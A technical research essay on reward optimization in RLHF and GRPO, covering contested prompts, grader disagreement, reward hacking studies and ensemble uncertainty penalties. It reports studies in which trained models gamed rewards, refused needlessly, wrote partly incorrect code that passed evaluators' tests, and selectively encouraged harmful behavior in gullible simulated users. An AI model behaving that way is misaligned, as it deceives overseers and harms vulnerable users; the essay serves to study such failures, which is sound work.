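When the same KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ applies to every prompt, the policy moves furthest from the reference model on prompts where rewards vary most between responses, whether or not the variation reflects real differences in quality. Suppose the reference model's responses to a prompt are all equally good, and their reward errors are normal with standard deviation $s$. The optimal policy then has an average error of $s^2/\beta$, and its KL divergence from the reference model is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. Raising $s$ from 0.2 to 1 multiplies both by 25. The policy would therefore move further on contested items if their errors varied more between responses. An error that raises the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally has no effect on the policy.

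With pass/fail rewards, the signal depends on how many of the sampled responses pass. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if $k$ of $G$ responses pass, one GRPO update on the prompt is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the passing responses more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the corresponding direction for the failing ones. The multiplier is 0.5 when 8 of 16 responses pass, 0.24 when one passes, and zero when all or none do.

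The multiplier doesn't fully determine the size of the update. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) points out that the squared advantages have the same sum in every group with mixed results. When only one response passes, $\bar s_+$ depends on that response alone, including its accidental features. An even split therefore gives a more consistent signal for about the same amount of noise.

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, express the same pattern as a weight on each prompt. If a share $\rho$ of the responses pass, GRPO's effective weight is $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. For RLOO, a related method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the weight is proportional to $\rho(1-\rho)$. Both weights are largest when half the responses pass, and Heckel and colleagues describe these methods as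 focusing on "ambiguous prompts".

In that phrase, "ambiguous" means that the policy passes some of the time, which can vary independently of whether raters disagree. The table assumes a fixed grader that passes A and fails B.

| | Policy passes about half the time | Policy nearly always passes |
|---|---|---|
| Graders agree | Math problem that the policy solves in half its attempts: strong signal | Easy math problem: weak signal |
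| Graders split | Parent's request, when the policy writes A and B equally often: strong signal | Parent's request, when the policy writes only A: weak signal |

Contested prompts may still start with pass rates near the middle more often than other prompts. A language model learns from text by people who disagree, so it might write both kinds of answer to a question that divides them. But under a fixed grader, the strong signal disappears once the policy has learned which answer passes.

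The peak at one half is also a design choice. Heckel and colleagues tested weights that favor prompts the policy usually fails, including prompts where every response fails. On arithmetic puzzles, one model's accuracy rose from 2.5% to about 80% with these weights and to 74% with the usual ones. The choice made no notable difference in two experiments with models that were already fairly capable. Such weights would put less emphasis on evenly split results and more on any contested item where the grader rejects every response.

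### Fixed labels and redrawn graders

A reward model is fixed while the policy trains, so it gives the same response the same score every time. This consistency matters on contested items. If five graders prefer A, five prefer B, and the fitted model favors A, the policy always gets a higher reward for A, and nothing in that reward reflects the split.

GRPO can greatly amplify such a preference. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives how the pass rate changes when each round of training solves GRPO's objective exactly. Suppose only A passes, the reference model writes A half the time, and $\beta = 1$. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the optimal policy writes A 73% of the time. With it, Mroueh's formula gives 88% after one round, 96% after two and 99% after three. As the results become more uniform, their standard deviation falls, so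 dividing by it gives the difference between passing and failing more weight relative to the KL penalty.

A developer could instead draw a new grader for every response. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in a controlled experiment. They trained models to add decimal numbers and introduced errors into an otherwise correct checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. Systematic false approvals were worse. When the checker approved any response containing the word "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code and invent its output, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. Approving any response containing "Certainly" did less harm, because the policy could add the word and still do the arithmetic, but accuracy leveled off below the level reached with a correct checker.

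The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In one test, the checker approved wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Allowing errors on only one side of the right answer made the checker more accurate at the start, but training ended worse. In the word tests, outcomes depended more on how often the policy already produced the triggering behavior and whether that behavior went along with correct answers.

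Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, similarly conclude from 58 studies that an error does the most damage when the policy can learn to reproduce it. For random errors, they measure signal strength as $J = 1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN}$, where FP is the share of bad responses that pass and FN is the share of good ones that fail. If we count the majority's view as correct and draw a grader at random for each response, a 6 to 4 split gives $J = 1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$, a fifth of the full signal. A 5 to 5 split gives zero, so the policy drifts without learning either answer.

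Studies disagree about how much random error training tolerates. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions reduced a model's final math score only from about 76% to 72%, and another in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Wrong labels that stay fixed are a different problem, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses even at moderate rates of wrong answers and finds no safe threshold. Those wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, so they were errors it was already likely to make.

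Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026; not the Li group behind PluriHarms) studied the effect of redrawing with real people in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. They trained language models to recommend films, books and music in reply to Reddit posts. About five people answered the average film request, usually with different titles. The standard method scores a list of recommendations against one person's answer at a time. For films, which person was drawn accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages, and in 55% of comparisons every list received the same score.

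Rewarding each list against everyone's titles together took 25% to 53% as many training steps as redrawing to reach the same quality. When training continued until neither method improved, the final results were much closer, which suggests that redrawing mainly slowed training. But these people's answers were compatible, since a list can include several films. On the parent's request, passing any response that at least one grader accepts would approve both A and B, which would remove the noise without resolving the graders' disagreement.

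Redrawn graders can still give contested items a larger share of training. Suppose a tenth of the prompts divide graders evenly, and the policy already passes 98% of the time on the rest. In groups of eight responses, over 99% of the contested prompts give mixed results, but only 15% of the settled ones do. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all responses pass or all fail, so contested prompts would make up about 42% of those it keeps. ThinkPrior, the method that Sha and colleagues propose, selects prompts that are likely to give mixed results. It ranks a prompt known to pass half the time above one whose pass rate is unknown. That works for math, where the policy can improve until it always passes. With evenly divided, redrawn graders, the pass rate stays at one half whatever the policy writes, so ThinkPrior would keep selecting the same prompts, and the policy would learn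 nothing from them.

### When dividing by the standard deviation changes the answer

Redrawing doesn't always average out under GRPO. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes that are partly random. The reward for each prediction was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the prediction equals the true probability.

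In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO learned to predict 1% whenever the true probability was below one half and 99% whenever it was above. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.24 for GRPO, but at most 0.005 for PPO, RLOO and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, the gap was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other methods. Accuracy was nearly identical because all the methods usually identified the more likely outcome.

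Suppose the true probability is 70%, and half the predictions in a group are 70% and half are 90%. The 90% prediction's reward is 0.25 higher if the outcome is yes and 1.10 lower if it is no. On average it is 0.15 lower, so the policy should move toward 70%. But GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which makes the gap 2 in both cases. The 90% prediction is then ahead by 2 in 70% of groups and behind by 2 in 30%, giving it an average advantage of 0.8 and pushing the policy in the wrong direction.

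The same arithmetic applies when one grader, drawn at random, scores a whole group on a numerical scale. Suppose six graders give A a 6 and B a 5, while the other four give A a 1 and B a 9. The averages are 4.0 for A and 6.6 for B. But in a group with equal numbers of A and B, GRPO converts every grader's scores to +1 and −1, so training moves toward A, which six of the ten graders prefer. Each minority grader's strong objection to A counts no more than each majority grader's slight preference for it. Averaging the graders' scores before GRPO normalizes them avoids this. Bereket and Leskovec mention preference modeling as a task with random outcomes, but they didn't test it, and their policies predicted probabilities instead of writing answers.

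A fixed reward model with numerical scores avoids the problem of redrawn graders, but the division can still direct more of the training toward the model's errors. Suppose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 on a settled prompt, while on a contested prompt the graders, on average, rate all responses equally good. If the reward error has a standard deviation of 0.2 on both, error makes up about 4% of the reward variance on the settled prompt and all of it on the contested one. Without the division, the contested prompt's squared advantages would total about a twenty-sixth of the settled prompt's. With it, the two totals are equal, so the policy gets a full-sized update from the contested prompt based entirely on error. Because the reward model is fixed, the error pushes the policy in the same direction each time the prompt comes up.

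*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better performance without the division when every response gets a noisy numerical score. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in a prompt's update after the division. This bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

Optimization can concentrate on contested items in this way only if the reward model gives contested responses similar scores. The ordinary models in *Diverging Preferences* mostly didn't, since their margins were about as large on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. When a model correctly represents an even split with a margin near zero, the remaining score differences are mostly error, which GRPO magnifies. Better reward modeling of disagreement could therefore make this problem worse unless the developer also removes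 GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards.

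## Has reward hacking been observed to concentrate on borderline cases?

The mechanisms above predict concentration only under certain conditions, such as when reward errors vary more between responses on contested prompts, so whether it happens has to be measured. "Concentrate" could mean that hacking is more frequent on contested prompts or that most hacking occurs there. Suppose 5% of prompts are contested, and a trained policy hacks the reward on 60% of those and on 20% of the rest. The hacking rate is three times as high on contested prompts, yet they account for only 14% of all hacking. If the policy already gave the same bad answers before training, optimization did not cause the concentration.

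### A test with ambiguous safety questions

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, ran the most direct test so far. They trained Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text, in four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each item paired an image with a question, and the model was supposed to answer benign items and refuse risky ones. After fine-tuning on example answers, which produced the baseline, they optimized the model with GRPO against one of three automated rewards:

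- The outcome-only reward depends on the item's risk label and on whether the response contains a refusal phrase. Refusing a risky item earns 3 points and answering it loses 3. On a benign item, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5.
- The answer-aware reward uses smaller amounts and adds up to 3 points for repeating words from a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also pays for naming things visible in the image, and subtracts points for words that appear in neither the reference nor a list of the image's contents.

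A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the oracle and labeled each response as reward hacking or not. Its instructions listed needless refusals, stock refusals and generic answers as examples of reward hacking. The hacking rate is the share of responses it labeled as reward hacking.

The clean setting contained only benign and risky items. The ambiguous setting added ambiguous items to both the training data and the test.

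| Reward | Model size | Clean | With ambiguous items | Gap in points | Relative increase | Implied rate on ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 2B | 42.6% | 48.1% | 5.5 | 13% | 58% |
| Outcome-only | 4B | 33.2% | 39.3% | 6.1 | 18% | 50% |
| Answer-aware | 2B | 25.5% | 30.6% | 5.1 | 20% | 40% |
| Answer-aware | 4B | 16.6% | 19.9% | 3.3 | 20% | 26% |
| Answer-aware | 8B | 14.5% | 19.5% | 5.0 | 34% | 29% |
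| Answer-aware | 32B | 11.9% | 15.8% | 3.9 | 33% | 23% |
| Evidence-aware | 2B | 27.7% | 36.7% | 9.0 | 32% | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. Only 182 of the 512 items in the mixed test (36%) were ambiguous, so the mixed rate understates how often the policy hacked on the ambiguous ones. If it hacked on the other items as often as in the clean test, its rate on ambiguous items was 1.4 to 2 times as high. Ambiguous items would then account for 43% to 52% of all hacking, and items with a clear label for the rest.

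Most of the individual gaps could be due to chance. The clean test has 320 items and the mixed test has 512, so the standard error of a gap is roughly 2.4 to 3.5 points if the two tests are independent samples. Only the 9-point gap exceeds two standard errors. Yao and colleagues report that the mixed rate was higher in every configuration, but all the models answered the same questions, so a few unusually difficult ambiguous items could have raised every mixed rate.

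### Why the policies drifted into refusal

Refusals also became more common in the ambiguous setting, especially under the outcome-only reward, which gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous item and 0.5 for answering it. However, the reference response to such an item is a helpful answer with a short safety note, and the oracle counts needless refusal as hacking. A policy that maximizes this reward on ambiguous items is therefore hacking by the oracle's definition. The researchers deliberately built this conflict into the reward, so the rise in refusals is weak evidence about errors that a reward model might learn from divided graders.

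The bonus for refusing can also affect clear items. In the clean training data, 36% of the items were risky. On that data, a policy that always refused would earn about 0.25 points more per item than one that always answered, before small adjustments for length and repetition. Adding the ambiguous items raises that advantage to about 0.73. A small model that is bad at recognizing risk may respond by refusing more benign questions. In that case, part of the gap comes from benign items, and the last column of the table overstates hacking on ambiguous ones. Separate rates for each type of item would show whether this happened, but Yao and colleagues report only combined rates.

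The answer-aware reward removes the bonus. Refusing an ambiguous item now scores -0.2 and answering it scores 0.5, yet gaps of 3 to 5 points remain. One plausible reason is that answering a risky item scores 4.5 points worse than refusing it, while refusing an ambiguous item scores only 0.7 worse than answering it (the reward then halves both amounts). A policy that can't tell a mildly risky item from a very risky one may do better by refusing both, even if people agree about each item.

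### Failures that training newly rewards

A hacking rate alone doesn't show whether training caused the failures. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR), which considers only the prompts where the trained model's response earns more reward than the baseline's:

$$\mathrm{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \,\big|\, r(y_{\text{trained}}) > r(y_{\text{baseline}})\big)$$

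Suppose 40 of 100 responses from the trained model are hacking, so the hacking rate is 40%. If 60 of the 100 receive a higher reward than the baseline's response to the same prompt, and 30 of those 60 are hacking, the NRFR is 50%. Because the NRFR is higher than the hacking rate, the reward increased disproportionately on failures. In the clean setting, the NRFR exceeded the hacking rate for the 2B and 32B models under both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards, but the gap was smaller under the answer-aware reward.

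The measure connects failures to what was rewarded, which the plain rate doesn't do. But it doesn't check whether the baseline's response also failed. If the baseline refused a harmless question in forty words and the trained model refuses it in eight, the length penalty gives the shorter refusal a higher reward, so it counts as a newly rewarded failure even though the refusal isn't new. A stricter version would also require the baseline's response to be acceptable.

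Yao and colleagues report the NRFR only for the clean setting, so we can't tell from it whether optimization creates more new failures on ambiguous items. The baseline may have handled these items badly even before optimization, since its fine-tuning data contained none. There is some evidence that training contributed to the failures. Under the outcome-only reward, the oracle's average score for responses, on a 10-point scale, fell more over training in the ambiguous setting than in the clean one.

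### Whether "ambiguous" means contested

An AI model, Qwen3.5-397B, assigned each item one of four risk levels, and the researchers called the low-risk and medium-risk items ambiguous. They describe these items as unclear even to human annotators, but report no human ratings of them. Raters could agree that an item belongs in one of these middle levels; for example, everyone might agree that a question about a kitchen knife carries a low risk.

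They also cite Heckel and colleagues' proof that reinforcement learning focuses on ambiguous prompts, but "ambiguous" there means the policy passes about half the time, not that people disagree.

The experiment also used fixed rules as rewards rather than a reward model trained on conflicting labels, so the rewards had no model uncertainty and no record of disagreement. The results show that a crude rule can fail near the boundary between answering and refusing. The experiment did not test whether a learned reward fails there because its raters disagreed.

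The oracle may also be least reliable on these items. Its input included the risk label and the reference response as well as the answer it was judging. If the parent's request were in the test with an ambiguous label, its reference would probably resemble response A, which explains the software and adds cautions. The oracle would then probably mark response B as a needless refusal, even though half the graders preferred it. The hacking rate on contested items therefore partly measures which response the reference resembles.

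Random mistakes by the oracle would also widen the gap. When fewer than half of the responses are hacking, the oracle has more good responses to misclassify than bad ones, so its mistakes raise the measured rate. If the true rate were the same on all items and the oracle erred only on ambiguous ones, it would have to misjudge about 14% of them for the 32B model and 29% for the 2B model to produce the whole answer-aware gap. In the stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec, the other two judges outvoted the average AI judge on about 14% of responses. So random error could plausibly explain the gap for the 32B model, but less easily for the 2B model. It can't explain the 9-point gap, which would require the oracle to be wrong more than half the time.

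### Hacking where judges agree

Some reward errors are the same on every prompt, and policies exploit them everywhere, including on uncontested prompts. Yao and colleagues also tested an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and subtracted a point for most other responses. When they trained the 8B model on it with RLOO, 86% of its responses to benign questions became worse than the baseline's. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a milder case in a chatbot trained partly to earn "Love" reactions from real users. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% under the strongest optimization, because affectionate sign-offs had often received that reaction.

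Policies can also exploit what evaluators fail to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human judgments taught models to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. The evaluators might all approve such a program, so measuring their disagreement would not reveal the problem.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much hacking occurs where strong judges agree. In rubric-based training, an AI judge checks each response against a list of criteria written for the prompt. Every 25 training steps, the researchers had three stronger models from different developers check the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as exploitation only if all three models rejected it.

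With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Much of the exploitation therefore involved verdicts that three strong judges agreed were wrong. But the measure can't show whether contested criteria are exploited more often, because a criterion that splits the three judges never counts as exploited.

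The responses often came close to meeting the exploited criteria. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the training judge gave credit for something the response had left unstated or unsupported, and in 29% it accepted something related to what the criterion required. These cases are borderline only for a weak judge, since stronger judges find them clear. A better judge can fix much of this hacking, but wouldn't help if competent graders disagreed.

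*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether focusing training on certain criteria increases hacking. It used POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria that some of the policy's sampled responses pass and others fail. Late in training on medical questions, 42.2% of all criteria were credited by the training judge but rejected by a stronger judge, compared with 40.4% under ordinary weights. The difference is small and comes from a single training run for each method. POW3R also favors criteria on which verdicts vary between responses, not between raters, so the result concerns how much signal a criterion supplies rather than rater disagreement.

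### Exploitation confined to a few users

The clearest demonstration is older, and in it reward hacking concentrated on certain users instead of certain items. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. One setting had users talk to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Some were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior, and their profiles implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The rest had profiles implying independence and gave sensible ratings.

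Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while treating the others appropriately. It did so even when the profiles didn't reveal that these users were gullible. On standard tests of flattery and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training. Hacking can therefore be almost entirely confined to a small group while barely changing average scores.

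The training method probably helped. According to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), each round sampled one response to each of 160 prompts and trained on only the ten responses with the highest rewards and the ten with the lowest. If 2% of users were gameable, about three of the 160 prompts would come from them. If the responses to those three prompts earned top ratings, they would make up 30% of the positive examples.

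Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO, which doesn't select between prompts in this way. They trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters, made half the users gameable, and measured how much more harmful the responses to gameable users were. In the therapy setting, this gap shrank with model size (rank correlation −0.84). The gap grew with model size when users asked for advice about trying something harmful for the first time (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72).

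In the therapy setting, three of the larger Qwen models started with no gap and then diverged, so any final gap came from training. Selective exploitation therefore also occurs with another training method, though not in every model. Because half the users were gameable, the experiment doesn't test whether GRPO would learn to target a 2% minority.

This finding may not carry over directly to contested items. The model could target gameable users because the conversation contained clues about who would rate it. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about paid graders, so it can learn only what works on average. On the parent's request, it can't give A to the graders who like A and B to the others. It could still learn to recognize the kind of request on which the reward is wrong, if such requests look alike.

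### The missing comparison

Searches turned up no study that breaks down overoptimization by human rater agreement. Some experiments come close but don't answer the question. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates learning from human feedback, randomly flipped different shares of the labels used to train reward models, then applied best-of-n selection. Label noise caused most of the overoptimization, and 25% was the lowest noise level tested that produced it. Inconsistent labels can therefore create errors that selection exploits. But the flips were random across the whole dataset, so the experiment can't show whether hacking is worse on the items with the most disagreement.

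*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates annotators who disagree, but their conflicting rewards apply to states designed as deceptive traps. The experiment therefore can't test whether hacking concentrates where annotators disagree, because that link is part of the setup.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on sets of 2,000 human comparisons of summaries, with a different level of rater agreement in each set. The model trained on the least agreed pairs was the least accurate, and its scores were nearly unrelated to experts' ratings of coherence (a rank correlation of −0.13, compared with 0.54 for a model trained on a mixture of agreement levels). But the study did not test whether a trained policy exploits the reward more on prompts where raters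 disagree. Gooding and Mansoor also attribute low agreement largely to pairs of similar quality, which is different from raters wanting different things.

The missing experiment would start with about twenty human votes per item, enough to separate even splits from near-unanimity. Contested and agreed prompts should have similar topics and equal numbers of training labels, so that disagreement isn't confused with a lack of data. The developer would fit a reward model, train a policy against it, and ask a new panel from the same population to judge responses from before and after training. If the target is the share of graders who approve, the reward model's predicted approval $\hat q$ can be compared directly with the panel's actual approval $q$:

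$$C = (\Delta \hat q - \Delta q)_{\text{contested}} - (\Delta \hat q - \Delta q)_{\text{agreed}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change during training. Suppose predicted approval on contested prompts rises from 50% to 80% while actual approval rises from 50% to 55%, and on agreed prompts the two rise from 85% to 95% and from 85% to 92%. The overstatement grows by 25 points on contested prompts and 3 on agreed ones, so $C$ is 22 points. A value near zero would mean that optimization exploits both kinds about equally. Using the change removes whatever errors the starting policy already had.

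*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends that any reported hacking rate state its unit of analysis, the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit. It also warns against combining rates for different kinds of hacking, which rules out pooling the figures above for image questions, medical criteria and simulated users. Researchers could use existing datasets with several votes per pair, such as MultiPref, to sort prompts roughly at first. People would still have to rate the trained policy's new responses, because the existing votes cover only the old ones.

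## What does an uncertainty penalty change, and when does it change nothing?

An uncertainty penalty lowers a response's reward by an amount that grows with the estimated uncertainty of that reward. A developer can apply one without knowing where reward hacking occurs, hoping it will have the most effect where the reward is least reliable. But training depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so a penalty can reverse the policy's preference on one prompt and have no effect on another. Most of the results below follow from the formulas for rewards and policies, not from experiments.

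### Four ways to combine an ensemble's scores

Suppose five reward models score the two answers to the parent's request. Response A complies by explaining the monitoring software, and response B declines.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for turning such scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, with $\lambda$ setting the penalty's strength. A fourth rule takes a lower quantile, such as the 25th percentile, the second-lowest of five scores.

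| Rule | A | B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.6 | A |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.2 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.5 | 0.55 | B |
| 25th percentile | 0 | 0.4 | B |

The mean offers limited protection because one model that greatly overrates a response still raises the average. The minimum protects against overrating as long as at least one model scores the response correctly or too low, but it ignores the other four scores. Unusually high scores increase the variance just as unusually low ones do, so a response can lose reward because one model scored it far above the others.

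*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the reward in best-of-n selection with the lower end of its confidence interval. More labels would narrow that interval, so the penalty on the parent's request would shrink even if the graders stayed evenly divided. A lower quantile of the values that different raters assign would stay low however many labels the developer collected.

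### One formula behind three of the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the first three rules from a single expression. They treat a response's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$, and imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with a less favorable distribution $Q$. The adversary pays a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $Q$ from $p$. The worst case is then

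$$\tilde r = \inf_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each possible reward by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescales, which shifts weight toward low rewards. If $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for shifting weight keeps the probabilities almost unchanged, so $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight concentrates on the lowest reward, so $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum.

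If the reward is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is $\exp(-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2)$. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-\beta$ gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. The lower quantile isn't a case of this formula. Hahami and colleagues suggest quantile-based rules for rewards with extreme outliers, where the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ becomes unstable.

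The derivation assumes that pessimism is appropriate. Hahami and colleagues start from a different, Bayesian position and obtain the same formula with the signs reversed, so uncertainty raises the reward to $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$. A developer who only wanted to maximize expected reward minus the usual KL penalty would use the plain mean. The argument for subtracting therefore depends on the winner's curse, the tendency of optimization to favor responses that the reward model overrates.

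Here $\beta$ also weights both the policy's KL penalty and the adversary's penalty. Hahami and colleagues set the two weights equal for simplicity and note that they could differ, so $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ is a convention. It can also make the uncertainty penalty very strong. With the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used with PPO, it gives $\lambda = 50$, whereas $\lambda = 0.5$ worked best in their best-of-n experiments.

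### How strongly the preference reverses

At $\beta = 1$, the penalized reward is $1.0 - 1.0/2 = 0.5$ for A and $0.6 - 0.1/2 = 0.55$ for B, so B now scores slightly higher than A. If the reference model produces each answer half the time, the optimal policy produces A 60% of the time without the penalty and 49% with it.

A smaller $\beta$ makes the reversal much stronger. With the same reference model, the log-odds of A against B are

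$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\beta} - \frac{\sigma_A^2 - \sigma_B^2}{2\beta^2}$$

Halving $\beta$ doubles the effect of the difference in means but quadruples the effect of the difference in variances. The table gives the optimal policy's odds under three versions of the reward. The last column applies the exact formula to the five scores instead of assuming a normal distribution.

| $\beta$ | Mean only | Normal formula | Exact formula |
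|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 for A | 1.05 to 1 for B | 1.08 to 1 for A |
| 0.5 | 2.2 to 1 for A | 2.7 to 1 for B | 1.2 to 1 for B |
| 0.1 | 55 to 1 for A | 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for B | 13 to 1 for B |

The odds for B at $\beta = 0.1$ are extreme mostly because $\lambda$ rises to 5. If the developer kept $\lambda$ at 0.5, they would be only 1.6 to 1. With $\lambda = 5$, response A gets a reward of −4, although no model scored it below 0. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a reward below the lowest score.

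At $\beta = 1$, the reversal depends on how the developer calculates the variance. The figures above divide the sum of squared deviations by four, as Hahami and colleagues do. Coste and colleagues divide by the number of models, which gives variances of 0.8 and 0.08. The penalized rewards are then 0.6 for A and 0.56 for B, so A stays ahead.

### Why the variance has to be accurate

If the estimated variance is twice the true one, the penalty is twice as large as intended. A developer can correct this by tuning $\lambda$ by trial and error if the variance is off by the same factor for every response, and Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuned penalties have worked partly for this reason. Fixing $\lambda$ at $1/(2\beta)$ rules out that correction, so the estimated variance must be calibrated, meaning that it matches the real size of the reward errors. Tuning $\lambda$ can't correct variance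 estimates that are off by different factors for different responses.

Hahami and colleagues partly blame poor calibration on the Bradley-Terry loss, because it treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same win. Keeping every label avoids this problem. But even accurate preference probabilities wouldn't guarantee an accurate variance, because comparisons don't determine the scale of a Gaussian reward model.

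The variance rule is sensitive to this free choice of scale. Suppose the model doubles every mean and standard deviation, which changes none of its predicted preferences. The means become 2.0 and 1.2, and the variances become 4.0 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalized rewards are 0 for A and 1.0 for B, so B's lead grows from 0.05 to 1.0. Lower quantiles would only double, so their order would stay the same.

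A small ensemble also estimates the variance poorly. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from $K$ models is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 71% for five models. If the true variance for A is 1.0, nine estimates in ten will fall between about 0.18 and 2.4, which gives penalties between about 0.09 and 1.2 at $\beta = 1$. Even if the developer knew both means exactly, the reversal would occur in only about 46% of independent ensembles of five. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 200 models.

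The means are uncertain too. With five models, the standard error of A's mean is 0.45, larger than the 0.4 gap between A and B. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because five scores give even less information about the rest of the distribution's shape. When applied to a few scores, the exact formula penalizes too little on average, and at small $\beta$ its result depends almost entirely on the lowest score.

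### Penalties that cancel

Suppose a developer measures how divided graders are on the parent's request and subtracts the same amount $c$ from the reward of every response to it. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-c)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')-c)/\beta}}$$

The factor $e^{-c/\beta}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, states the general result: two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt have the same optimal policy. GRPO removes $c$ when it subtracts the group's mean reward, and $c$ doesn't affect best-of-n because it doesn't change the ranking.

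A developer could therefore identify every contested prompt, subtract the same large penalty from the reward of every response to it, and still get the same optimal policy. A penalty can change that policy only if it differs between responses to the same prompt.

Ensembles can also produce meaningless differences in variance between responses, because each member's rewards can include an arbitrary constant. If model 1 scores both responses 3 points higher and model 5 scores both 3 points lower, each model's margin and the mean rewards stay the same. But the variances become 8.5 for A and 5.8 for B, and with $\lambda = 0.5$, B now leads by 0.95. If model 1's scores instead fall by 3 points and model 5's rise by 3, the variances are 2.5 and 3.4, and A leads by 0.85.

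Subtracting each model's average score for the responses being compared removes these arbitrary constants. With only two responses, however, it also removes the penalty's effect. If a model scores A some distance above the pair's average, it scores B the same distance below, so the two scores vary equally across models and the penalties cancel. Penalizing A more than B requires another point of comparison, such as a third response whose quality isn't in doubt.

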